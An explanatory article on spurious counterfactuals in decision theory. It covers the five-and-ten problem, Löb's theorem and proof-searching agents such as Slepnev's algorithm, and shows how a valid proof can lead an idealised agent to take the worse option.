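# Spurious counterfactuals: how an agent's reasoning about actions it does not take can mislead it

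## The five-and-ten problem and the logic behind it

In decision theory, a counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if an agent did something it does not do. Choosing depends on such statements. Someone deciding between two jobs will take at most one, but has to judge how each would turn out. A spurious counterfactual is a false evaluation of an untaken action, which the agent accepts only because it does not take that action. The error mainly threatens agents that can reason about themselves, such as a computer program that can read its own code and work out mathematically what it will return. Contributors to the forum LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of artificial agents, have worked on the problem since about 2010, mostly with idealised agents that decide by proving theorems.

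The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. There is no opponent and no hidden information. The name appears in Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a brief technical note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the problem to introduce the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The agent should clearly take the ten, but it is hard to write down a general method of reasoning that leads it to do so when it can also work out its own behaviour.

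Textbook decision theory avoids the difficulty by treating the world as a function from actions to outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons from outside and is not part of the game. An agent inside its own world does not have such a function. Its action is part of the world, and if the agent is a deterministic program, its action is a mathematical fact determined by its code. If the code returns "ten", asking what would happen if the agent took the five means asking what would happen if the program returned something it does not return, which is similar to asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54.

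People can easily reason about actions they know they won't take. Someone who knows they will take the ten can still say that taking the five would get them five dollars. If they also think about themselves, taking the five may start to seem odd (*Embedded Agency* gives the example "I'd have to be blind!"), but the odd prediction is about the worse bill, and they still take the ten. A formal agent could hold an equally absurd belief about the better bill. Demski and Garrabrant do not claim to know what people do differently. They study the case because it is about as simple as a decision can be, since the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum, and the usual accounts of "what would happen if" already fail in it. They are not worried that future machines will go wrong by deducing their own actions.

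### Probability zero and false premises

One common way to evaluate an action is to ask what the agent should expect, given that it takes the action. The tool for this is conditional probability. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its entry *Counterfactuals* (2019), gives the usual definition:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Let A be "the agent takes the five" and B be "the agent gets five dollars". If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it takes the five, and it gets five dollars in all of those cases, the formula gives 0.01 / 0.01, which is 1. The answer is the same if the chance is one in a million. But if the agent has worked out that it will take the ten, P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so it provides no estimate for taking the five.

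The standard idealisation in probability theory is a Bayesian reasoner that assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, such a reasoner should know its own action if it knows its own source code. This idealisation therefore rules out the reply that nobody is ever quite certain of their own actions.

An agent that reasons by logic instead of probability might look for true statements of the form "if I take the five, then I get this much". In classical logic, the natural reading of "if P then Q" is the material conditional, P → Q, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. So whenever P is false, P → Q is true regardless of Q, and logicians call it vacuously true. Mathematicians rely on this convention all the time. For example, every prime number between 24 and 28 is even, because there are no primes in that range. The convention is harmless there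 because nobody uses the statement to choose an action.

With the two bills it matters a good deal. Suppose again that the agent takes the ten, and compare three claims about the five.

| Claim | As a material conditional | As an ordinary counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes the five, it gets $5 | true | true |
| If the agent takes the five, it gets $0 | true | false |
| If the agent takes the five, it gets $1,000,000 | true | false |

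All three material conditionals are true, so they are no use for comparing the bills. If the agent took the five instead, every material conditional about taking the ten would be true and useless in the same way.

Ordinary speech works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given what she thought of consumerism. Both parts of each sentence are false, so a rule based only on the truth or falsity of the parts would give the two sentences the same truth value. No such rule, including the one for the material conditional, can therefore capture counterfactuals.

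The grammatical mood of a conditional matters too. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is a reasonable inference from the fact that Kennedy was shot, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim. A similar distinction applies to the bills. Learning that the agent did take the five would be a reason to suspect a bug in its code. To choose, however, the agent needs the second kind of conditional, which describes what it would have if it took the five.

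Whether a statement of that sort is true evidently depends on which facts stay fixed under the supposition. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match. If someone had struck the match, it would have lit, but only if it had still been dry and the room had still had oxygen. Listing all the background facts is laborious, and doing so without using further counterfactuals is even harder.

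When an agent knows facts about itself, its conclusion about an action can depend on which background facts it uses. Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*, gave an early example in August 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent can choose among actions A1, A2 and so on, each worth its own number. It evaluates A7 and gets 7. It then considers A6. Because it is a utility maximiser and already knows of an option worth 7, it reasons that if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7, although A6 is worth 6. The same puzzle appears in dollars on the LessWrong wiki, under the heading *5-and-10*, where a money-maximiser that supposes it takes the five infers that five dollars must be more than ten.

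Drescher argued that a false premise has led the agent to a contradiction, so it has to drop one of the facts it is reasoning from. If it drops the fact that A6 is worth 6, it concludes that A6 is worth at least 7. If it drops the fact that it maximises utility, it keeps the right value. Most people would drop the second fact without noticing. In a later exchange, under Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Drescher called the example a simple illustration of the need to specify what to hold fixed, and added that different specifications give different senses of "if". Classical logic doesn't specify what to hold fixed, since a proof may use any axiom and any fact already proved, including facts about the prover. Philosophers' theories of impossible suppositions are largely attempts to specify it.

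### Programs that contain their own description

To make the problem exact, researchers write both the agent and its world as computer programs. The agent program A() takes no input and returns an action. The universe program U() takes no input either and returns the utility that results, which here is just the number of dollars. In the five-and-ten problem, U() runs A() and does the following:

- if A() = 10, return 10
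- if A() = 5, return 5

A reader outside the problem can easily find out what taking the five is worth by replacing the agent's code with a program that always returns 5 and running U() again. This works only because the reader treats the agent as a replaceable part. Demski and Garrabrant observe that splitting the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole is most of the work, and that whoever states the problem has already done it. The agent does not observe this split. It has a description of one universe, U(), in which one program, A(), runs and returns one value.

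One might doubt that a program can have such a description at all, since U() contains A(), and a program that stored a full copy of its own text would have to be longer than itself. The way round this is quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a template of part of its text and rebuilds the rest by inserting a quotation of the template into the template. An English instruction can do the same:

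Write this phrase and then write it again in quotation marks: "Write this phrase and then write it again in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the quoted phrase reproduces the whole original line. A program built this way can compute its own source code and use it like any other data, including to search for proofs about what that code returns. Fallenstein mentions this in passing because the agents in the 2013 note must identify which theorem to search for, and that theorem refers to their own action.

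The proofs use Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed how to code symbols, statements and entire proofs as numbers. Graham Priest, in an essay for *Inference* (2021), notes that this idea should be familiar now that every computer stores its programs as strings of zeros and ones. With such a coding, "this program returns 10" becomes a statement of arithmetic, and so does "there is a proof of P in PA", which logicians abbreviate as □P.

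Truth, provability, consistency and soundness are easy to confuse. A statement is *true* if it holds of the actual natural numbers. It is *provable* in PA if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps. A system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound, and the arguments in this field assume it.

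Provability makes the problem with vacuous truth worse. If a program halts and returns a value, PA can prove that it does, because a step-by-step record of the computation amounts to a proof. So if A() returns 10, PA proves A() = 10. It therefore proves that A() = 5 is false, and from that it proves A() = 5 → U() = 0, A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000, and every other statement of that form. Fallenstein states the general result that once an agent takes action *a*, the system can prove that the agent does not take any other action *b*, and therefore that taking *b* implies anything.

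PA's proofs here contain no mistake. Each of these conditionals is true, so a more careful or more reliable proof system would prove them as well. Whether an agent finds such a proof *before* it acts depends on how it searches and on what it does with the proofs it finds. Löb's theorem explains how an agent can find one while it is still deciding, even though the proof appears to need the decision as a premise.

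### Löb's theorem

The theorem resolves a question about self-reference. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a system can prove a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. The answer is not obvious, because the sentence would be true if it were provable and false if it were not, and both seem possible.

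Martin Löb showed that the system does prove it, first in a lecture at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam and then in a four-page note, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). The first version of the note dealt with Henkin's sentence alone. It was the journal's referee who suggested the general form in which logicians now know the result:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

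If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. PA also proves the formalized version of this statement, □(□P → P) → □P.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for any statements X and Y.

- (a) If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. Given a proof, PA can check it and confirm that it exists.
- (b) PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Anyone who has proofs of X → Y and of X can join them into a proof of Y.
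- (c) PA proves □X → □□X. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of PA about itself.

It also needs a sentence L whose content is "if this sentence is provable, then P". More exactly, PA must prove that L is equivalent to □L → P. Löb built the sentence by substitution. The formula "if the result of putting the number *x* into formula number *x* is provable, then P" has its own code number, *k*. Substituting *k* for *x* gives a sentence about "the result of putting *k* into formula number *k*", which is that same sentence. Quining works the same way, but with quotation marks instead of code numbers.

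Now assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → P), because L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → P), by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by (b) once more.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, by (a), since PA has now proved L.
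10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 show that if L is provable, then so is P. They hold for any statement P, true or false. The assumption is first used at line 7, where it lets PA pass from "P is provable" to "P". Line 7 is L itself, so PA has proved L. This meets the condition in L, that L is provable, and P follows.

The argument resembles a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any sentence. Reasoning much like the above appears to prove A. Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942, and Löb ended his note with a version of it, again at the referee's suggestion. Priest compares the two arguments and finds the same structure in both. But the paradox assumes that every sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. PA has no corresponding rule for provability, so □P → P has to be proved separately for each P.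 This is why the reasoning produces a theorem in PA but an absurdity in the paradox.

If PA is sound, □P → P is true for every P, since whatever PA proves is true. Surprisingly, Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, in which case the implication adds nothing.

When P is the statement 2 + 2 = 5, PA refutes P, so within PA "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable", which amounts to saying that PA is consistent. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains, if PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, derives in the same way,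 with a contradiction as P. It also gives PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" as an example of a consistent but unsound system. The axiom is false, but adding it causes no contradiction because PA cannot disprove it.

Adding the missing trust as an extra rule does not help either. If a system has a rule that whatever it proves is true, and the rule also covers proofs that use the rule itself, then the system proves □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every P, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used to model agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent in this way once they admit self-referring sentences. A *stronger* system can safely include the principle that everything PA proves is true, but not the same principle about itself. Priest argues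 that an arithmetic that captures the truths about numbers ought to prove every instance of □P → P, since every instance is true, and he points to systems that do. However, those systems contain contradictions and give up the general rule that P and P → Q together yield Q. The agents in the literature on spurious counterfactuals use ordinary PA.

This matters for choosing between bills because a program that searches for proofs and acts on them can make a statement true by finding a proof of it. Consider a program that goes through all the proofs in PA, one after another, and returns 1 if it ever finds a proof that it returns 1. Let P be "this program returns 1". PA can prove from the code that if a proof of P exists, the program will find it and return 1, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the program does return 1. This is Henkin's sentence in the form of a program.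 In an introduction to the theorem that MIRI released in 2015, Patrick LaVictoire gave this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, as the short answer to why the institute's papers so often cite a result from 1955.

The effect can be useful. *Math for AI safety* uses it to show that two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But the effect can also apply to a claim that some action is worthless, which is why some agents in the five-and-ten problem take the $5.

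In general, an agent judges an action to be bad, so it does not take the action and never sees how it would have turned out. Garrabrant describes this obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* as "untaken actions are not observable". Further reasoning may not correct the judgment either. If the agent reasons with material conditionals, not taking the action makes "if I took it, the result would be bad" true, so the agent can check its reasoning, find no false step, and continue to judge the action bad.

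## 2009 to 2010: agents that choose by proving what each action implies

The first agents that chose by proof came out of a debate about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has divided decision theorists since 1969. A predictor with an excellent record offers an agent two boxes. One box holds $1,000. The other, which is opaque, holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Many philosophers argue that the agent should take both, because the boxes are already filled and taking both brings an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque one holds. But agents who take both get $1,000, while agents who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000.

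When the agent is a program, the predictor may be another program that computes the same answer. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky compares this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one display knows what the other shows, although no signal has passed between them. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. The agent works out the consequences on a causal diagram that has to include the links between computations, but Yudkowsky had no general method for drawing those links.

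Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, wanted the agent to find those links for itself. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an agent with source code S receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output Y. It cares about the behaviour of a list of programs, which may include the physical universe. Some of these programs call S directly, and others call a different program that always returns the same output as S. For each possible Y, the agent estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the Y with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition" component, which Dai left unspecified because nobody had a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts.

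The proposal became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. In its developed form, it selects the policy that gives the best expected result if the agent's algorithm adopts it. "Updateless" means that the agent does not revise the probabilities of its programs when it observes something. Dai illustrates this with a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks for the $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, since paying can now only cost it money. Dai's agent pays because it still counts both outcomes of the toss. A policy of paying leaves it with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

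### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Vladimir Nesov called this kind of influence "ambient control" and explained it in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Since U() takes no input, its code alone fixes what it returns. It is tempting to treat the place where U() calls A() as an input and try out each action there, as the outside reader did with the two bills. Nesov gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which this fails. The predictor runs a program A2(), whose code looks nothing like the agent's but whose output is the same. The universe program marks the agent's action as an input and does the following:

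- put 0 in the opaque box if A2() = 2, and 1,000,000 otherwise
- return the contents of the opaque box, plus 1,000 if the action is 2

Here action 1 means taking only the opaque box and action 2 means taking both. Substituting 1 and then 2 in the marked place doesn't change A2(), so action 2 always yields 1,000 more. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes. A2() also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 1,000.

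Nesov proposes removing the marking. The agent should treat the universe as one fixed program and work out from its code everything that depends on the decision, including the prediction. The problem statement then doesn't need to list what would happen under each action, and the agent only needs to value what the actual universe program returns.

A reader of Slepnev's post, discussed below, objected that counterfactuals need no such treatment because they follow from physical laws. The gas laws, for example, let us calculate what the pressure would be if the temperature doubled. A reply pointed out that using physical counterfactuals to make decisions leads back to the same mistake. Suppose two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one copy imagines a physical change to itself alone, the other copy's move stays the same, so betrayal looks better whatever that move is.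 Both copies reason this way, so they betray each other. The agent needs to know what would happen if its *program* returned something else, and it was not obvious what that could mean for a program with only one possible output.

### Slepnev's algorithm

Vladimir Slepnev proposed an answer in August 2010. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, proofs take the place of Dai's mathematical intuition. The agent A() has the source code of both A() and U(), and it does the following:

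1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof establishes a statement of the form A() = a → U() = u, record the action a and the utility u.
3. At the end of the search, return the action recorded with the largest u.

The search always ends, because there are only finitely many proofs up to a given length. An agent that ran U() to see what happened might never finish, since U() calls A(), which would run U() again. If the search finds no statement of the right form, the agent needs a default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero. Any ordinary programming language could express the algorithm, though Slepnev agreed that it was completely impractical.

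In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs A(). U() puts 0 in the opaque box if A() = 2 and 1,000,000 otherwise, then returns the contents of that box, plus 1,000 if A() = 2. The agent finds two short proofs.

- Suppose A() = 1. Then the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and U() adds nothing. So A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.
- Suppose A() = 2. Then the opaque box holds 0 and U() adds 1,000. So A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

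Neither proof uses the code of A(). The larger utility is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1 and gets the million. If the predictor ran Nesov's A2() instead, the search would also have to find a proof that A2() and A() return the same value. The two derivations would then work as before.

One of these two conditionals has a false premise, because A() does not return 2. PA can eventually prove every conditional with that premise, including A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000, so it may seem lucky that the agent did not find a proof of that one and take both boxes.

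Slepnev explains that the agent acts on only one conditional, the one with the largest u, and makes its premise true by acting on it. Suppose the search found A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000 and nothing higher. The agent would return 2, making the premise true. If PA is sound, the conditional would also be true, so U() would have to return 5,000,000. But U() returns 1,000 when the agent takes both boxes, so no such proof can lie within the limit. The same reasoning applies to any U() for which the search finds the genuine value of every action. The agent receives the utility it acts on, and no other action has a higher genuine value.

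A further argument is that, if PA is consistent, the agent can prove only one value for the action it does *not* take. Suppose it proved two values for taking both boxes, say 1,000 and 2,000. U() can't return both, so PA would prove that A() is not 2. A few more steps would prove A() = 2 → U() = u for any u, including some u above 1,000,000. The agent would record that value and return 2. PA would then prove A() = 2 from the record of the computation, contradicting its earlier proof that A() is not 2, and so would be inconsistent. A commenter on the post gave the full argument and concluded that 1,000,000 and 1,000 are the only values the agent can prove for its two actions.

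Slepnev takes this to explain what it means to say that a deterministic program "could" do something else. Even if the program has complete copies of its own code and the world's code, each option still appears to have one definite consequence, and the program never proves that all but one of the options are impossible, however long it searches.

These arguments require the genuine proofs to fit within the length limit. The proofs take a few lines in Newcomb's problem, but a complicated U() could make them longer than any limit chosen in advance. The agent must also keep searching after finding them and compare values only at the end. If it acted as soon as it had one value for each action, it might find a spurious low value for the better action before the genuine one. The argument from two values needs extra room within the limit, because the steps from the contradiction to the very high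 utility must also fit. Finally, U() must depend on A() only through the value it returns. Slepnev conceded that no agent does well in every universe that can read its code or time its search, since such a universe could single out that agent for punishment.

### Why the agent cannot use this argument

A commenter on Slepnev's post asked why, if a reader can prove that the agent returns 1, the agent can't do the same, since it has its own source code and searches through proofs. After proving A() = 1, the agent could prove that A() is not 2, and then that taking both boxes yields a billion, so the algorithm would fail.

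The commenter then resolved this by noticing that the reader's proof assumes PA is consistent. Proving the two conditionals about 1,000,000 and 1,000 does not settle what the agent will do, because a later proof might assign a higher utility to taking both boxes. If PA were inconsistent, a long enough search would find such a proof. The agent could rule this out by the reader's argument only if it could prove that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove this.

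PA does prove A() = 1 from the complete record of the agent's computation, but that record includes the entire search, so it is far longer than any proof the agent examines. A much shorter proof can't exist, because if PA proved A() = 1 with a little room left under the length limit, the agent would extend the proof to derive an enormous utility for action 2 and return 2. A commenter on Nesov's essay made the general point that an agent that proves it will take an action, with enough room left to extend the proof, does not take that action. In Slepnev's algorithm this protection depends on the length limit. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) instead uses the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it.

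The protection also disappears if someone gives the agent a seemingly harmless fact about itself. One reader suggested adding an axiom that the agent maximises utility, meaning that if one action implies a higher utility than a second, the agent does not take the second. Someone replied with a derivation of a contradiction, which follows in the numbering used here.

1. A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, from the code of U().
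2. A() is not 2, from line 1 and the new axiom.
3. A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000, from line 2, because the premise is false.
4. A() is not 1, from lines 1 and 3 and the new axiom.

The agent must take one of the two actions, so lines 2 and 4 cannot both hold. The reply recommended excluding the rule that turns arguments into actions from the theory in which the agent finds those arguments. The agent may know that it maximises utility, but it should not use that knowledge to work out the results of its actions. The agent in Drescher's example of A6 and A7 went wrong by using the fact that it maximises utility. Fallenstein's 2013 note on the five-and-ten problem links back to the discussion in which Drescher posted that example.

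The consistency problem returns when two such agents deal with each other. Identical copies in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma can avoid it, because each can prove that both return the same move. If the payoffs differ slightly between the players, that proof no longer works, and each agent must prove something about how the other will choose. Slepnev noted in the comments that any proof that such an agent makes a particular choice must also show that the agent will not find a proof of something better, which again amounts to assuming that its proof system is consistent.

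Slepnev claimed success only for an agent's counterfactuals about *itself*, and warned that an agent reasoning about another agent in the same way would "fail miserably". The safeguard worked because the agent made the premise of its chosen conditional true by taking the action, but it can't do this for a premise about another agent's action. If it proves that the other agent won't take some action, it can then prove any claim about what follows if the other agent does, and nothing it does afterwards will expose the error.

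### True conditionals that mislead

Even among the agent's own actions, the correctness argument covers only the one it takes. Another commenter considered a search that finds A() = 1 → U() = 5 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Slepnev's argument shows that the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1. The commenter saw no clear meaning in that last claim beyond the fact that the search had found the conditional. This did not seem to be a problem for Slepnev's agent, as long as the universe program was simple enough for the proofs to fit, but it did seem to be one for an agent that used probabilities, as Dai's was meant to.

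Suppose the agent uses a function that assigns a probability to each statement of the form A() = a → U() = u, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A designer has several candidate functions and wants to keep the trustworthy ones. The designer could test them by penalising any function that gives high probability to statements that turn out to be false. The commenter found an "evil" function that passes this test, having once thought the test might be enough.

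In the example, U() returns 1,000 if A() = 1, and 5 otherwise. The probability function gives 99% to A() = 1 → U() = 1 and 99% to A() = 2 → U() = 5. If the remaining 1% goes to U() = 5 for action 1 and U() = 1 for action 2, their expected utilities are 1.04 and 4.96. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 would have given it 1,000.

Both statements that the function favoured are true, but the first is true only vacuously, because an agent that follows the function never takes action 1. If the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 1,000 and the function would have failed the test.

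A reply to the comment pointed out that a module of this kind can be completely truthful and still evil, because truth and provability differ. Slepnev's agent would do well in this universe, because A() = 1 → U() = 1,000 can be proved from the code of U() in a line or two, and the agent records the 1,000 whatever else it finds. The probability function can give that conditional no weight, and a test that penalises only confidence in false statements will not penalise the omission.

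## 2010 to 2013: how a valid proof can make an agent take the worse action

Slepnev's 2010 agent compares all the values it has proved only after its search ends, and small changes to this design make it vulnerable to misleading proofs, called spurious proofs. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action has some value, but it works only because the agent does not take that action. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another LessWrong contributor, orthonormal, asked for a precise example, and Slepnev posted one in March 2012. Demski and Garrabrant later used a shorter agent that makes the mechanism easier to follow.

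### An agent that takes the five

The universe program U() is the usual one for the five-and-ten problem, which returns the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent A() does the following:

1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
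3. Otherwise, return 10.

The agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five is worth more. If the search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the design looks cautious and one would not expect it to find one.

Let P be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0". We can reason about P in PA as follows.

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of P.
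2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is vacuously true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true.

Lines 2 to 5 depend on the supposition in line 1, so PA has so far proved only that *if* the search finds a proof of P, then P is true. Ignoring the time limit for now, this is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P without any supposition. The search finds the proof, the agent returns 5, and it gets $5.

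PA has proved nothing false here. A proof that the ten is worth nothing leads the agent to reject the ten, and that rejection makes the proof valid.

Only P could have this effect. Of the nine sentences the agent considers, three have x greater than y. They give the five and the ten the values 5 and 0, 10 and 0, or 10 and 5. If the agent proves any of them, it takes the five, and U() returns 5. A sound system therefore cannot prove either sentence in which taking the five yields 10, which leaves only P.

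*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on the same forum, simplifies the agent's rule. The code of U() guarantees the first half of P. It also guarantees that U() returns 10, and not 0, if the agent takes the ten, so the second half of P can be true only if the agent does not take the ten. Within PA, P is therefore equivalent to "A() returns 5". The rule looks sensible only because it is written as a comparison of dollar amounts. It makes the agent take the five if it can prove that it will take the five. Apart from the numbers, this is the program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1.

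The agent's search also finds a one- or two-line proof of the genuine sentence, in which taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. This proof has no effect, because x (5) is smaller than y (10) and the agent acts only on proofs that the five yields more.

### What changes when the search is limited

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but this agent stops searching after a certain time. If every proof of P were too long for the agent to find, it would take the ten. Showing that a program that halts can really fail this way requires a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. Critch (2016) proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

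Critch measures a proof in characters, since a proof of three lines is not short if one of the lines is too long for any computer to store. The theorem deals with a statement P(k) that contains a number k, which can be the length limit of some program's search. It also uses a computable function f. In words, it is this:

- Suppose PA proves, for every k at once, that if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k) is true.
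- Suppose also that f(k) grows fast enough.
- Then there is some threshold such that PA proves P(k) for every k above it.

How fast f must grow depends on how long the system's proofs about other proofs are. Given a proof of n characters, PA can prove that this proof exists, but the second proof may be longer than the first. Critch writes E(n) for a bound on the second proof's length, and calls E the proof expansion function. f(k) must outgrow E applied to any constant multiple of log k. For practical theorem provers, Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k, as a limit of f(k) = k characters easily does.

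The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log k digits. Critch's proof follows Löb's, using a sentence L(k) that means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then P(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Suppose L(k) has a proof of the permitted length. PA can then prove that this proof exists, and can combine the two proofs into a proof of P(k). For large k the result fits into f(k) characters, so by the first assumption P(k) is true. PA has now proved L(k) for all large k, in one argument whose length does not depend on k. Turning this into a proof for a particular k only requires writing in that number, which takes about log k characters. This is less than g(k) when k is large, so L(k) does have a proof of the permitted length, and P(k) follows.

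Critch applies the theorem to a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is above some threshold, although each seems to wait for the other until both searches run out. The theorem applies because the code guarantees that if there is a proof within the limit that FairBot cooperates with itself, then it does. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against itself, and at first all of them, like Critch, either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

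The agent with the two bills fits the same template. Suppose it searches every proof of up to k characters, and let P(k) be the sentence P for that version of the agent. Lines 1 to 5 above show, for every k, that a proof of P(k) within the limit makes P(k) true. By the bounded theorem, PA proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. The length of that proof grows only with log k, so for large k it is well under k characters, and the agent finds it and takes the five. If the limit is too small for any relevant proof, the same agent takes the ten by default, so a longer search can lead it to a worse choice.

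The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not how large it is, so it doesn't establish whether the limit in a particular example is above it. Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019) presents a later version of the result as a theorem about systems with bounded resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

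### Why the same argument does not prove that the agent takes the ten

Nothing in Löb's theorem distinguishes the two bills, so several readers of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the original LessWrong version of the part of *Embedded Agency* on this subject, tried the argument the other way round. Let M be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 0, and A() = 10 → U() = 10". If PA could prove M in the way it proves P, it would prove both that the agent takes the five and that it takes the ten. One reader, Eigil Rischel, at first concluded that the system was inconsistent.

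The problem is the step from □M to M. The agent's code has an instruction to return 5 as soon as it finds a proof of P, but no instruction to return 10 when it finds a proof of M. The agent returns 10 only if its search finds no proof that taking the five gives the higher payoff.

To get from "M is provable" to "M is true", PA would therefore have to rule out such a proof. A reader who trusts PA can do this. M and the code of U() together imply that the agent does not take the five. A proof favoring the five would make the agent take it, and PA could prove that it had done so, which would be a contradiction. But this argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. After an exchange with another reader, Gurkenglas, Rischel wrote that choosing the ten, which requires not finding a proof, seems easier than choosing the five, which requires finding one, but is not *provably* easier.

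A reader, Jozdien, asked why the argument favours the five, and Demski answered that the asymmetry must come from the agent's source code. An agent that looked for proofs in favour of the ten, and took the five by default, would take the ten by the same Löbian reasoning, with no better grounds for doing so. Suppose U() paid $5 for the bill marked ten and $10 for the bill marked five. The reversed agent would still take the bill marked ten, because it could prove that this bill gave it $5 and, vacuously, that the other gave it $0.

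One could remove the default and let the agent act on the first proof it finds that ranks one bill above the other, whichever bill that is. The order in which the agent searches the proofs can then decide what it does, and so which statements about it are true. People who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection, Demski points out, and don't consider that the order could affect which theorems are true. Demski thinks it would be easy to use a prover that happens to favour the five without noticing.

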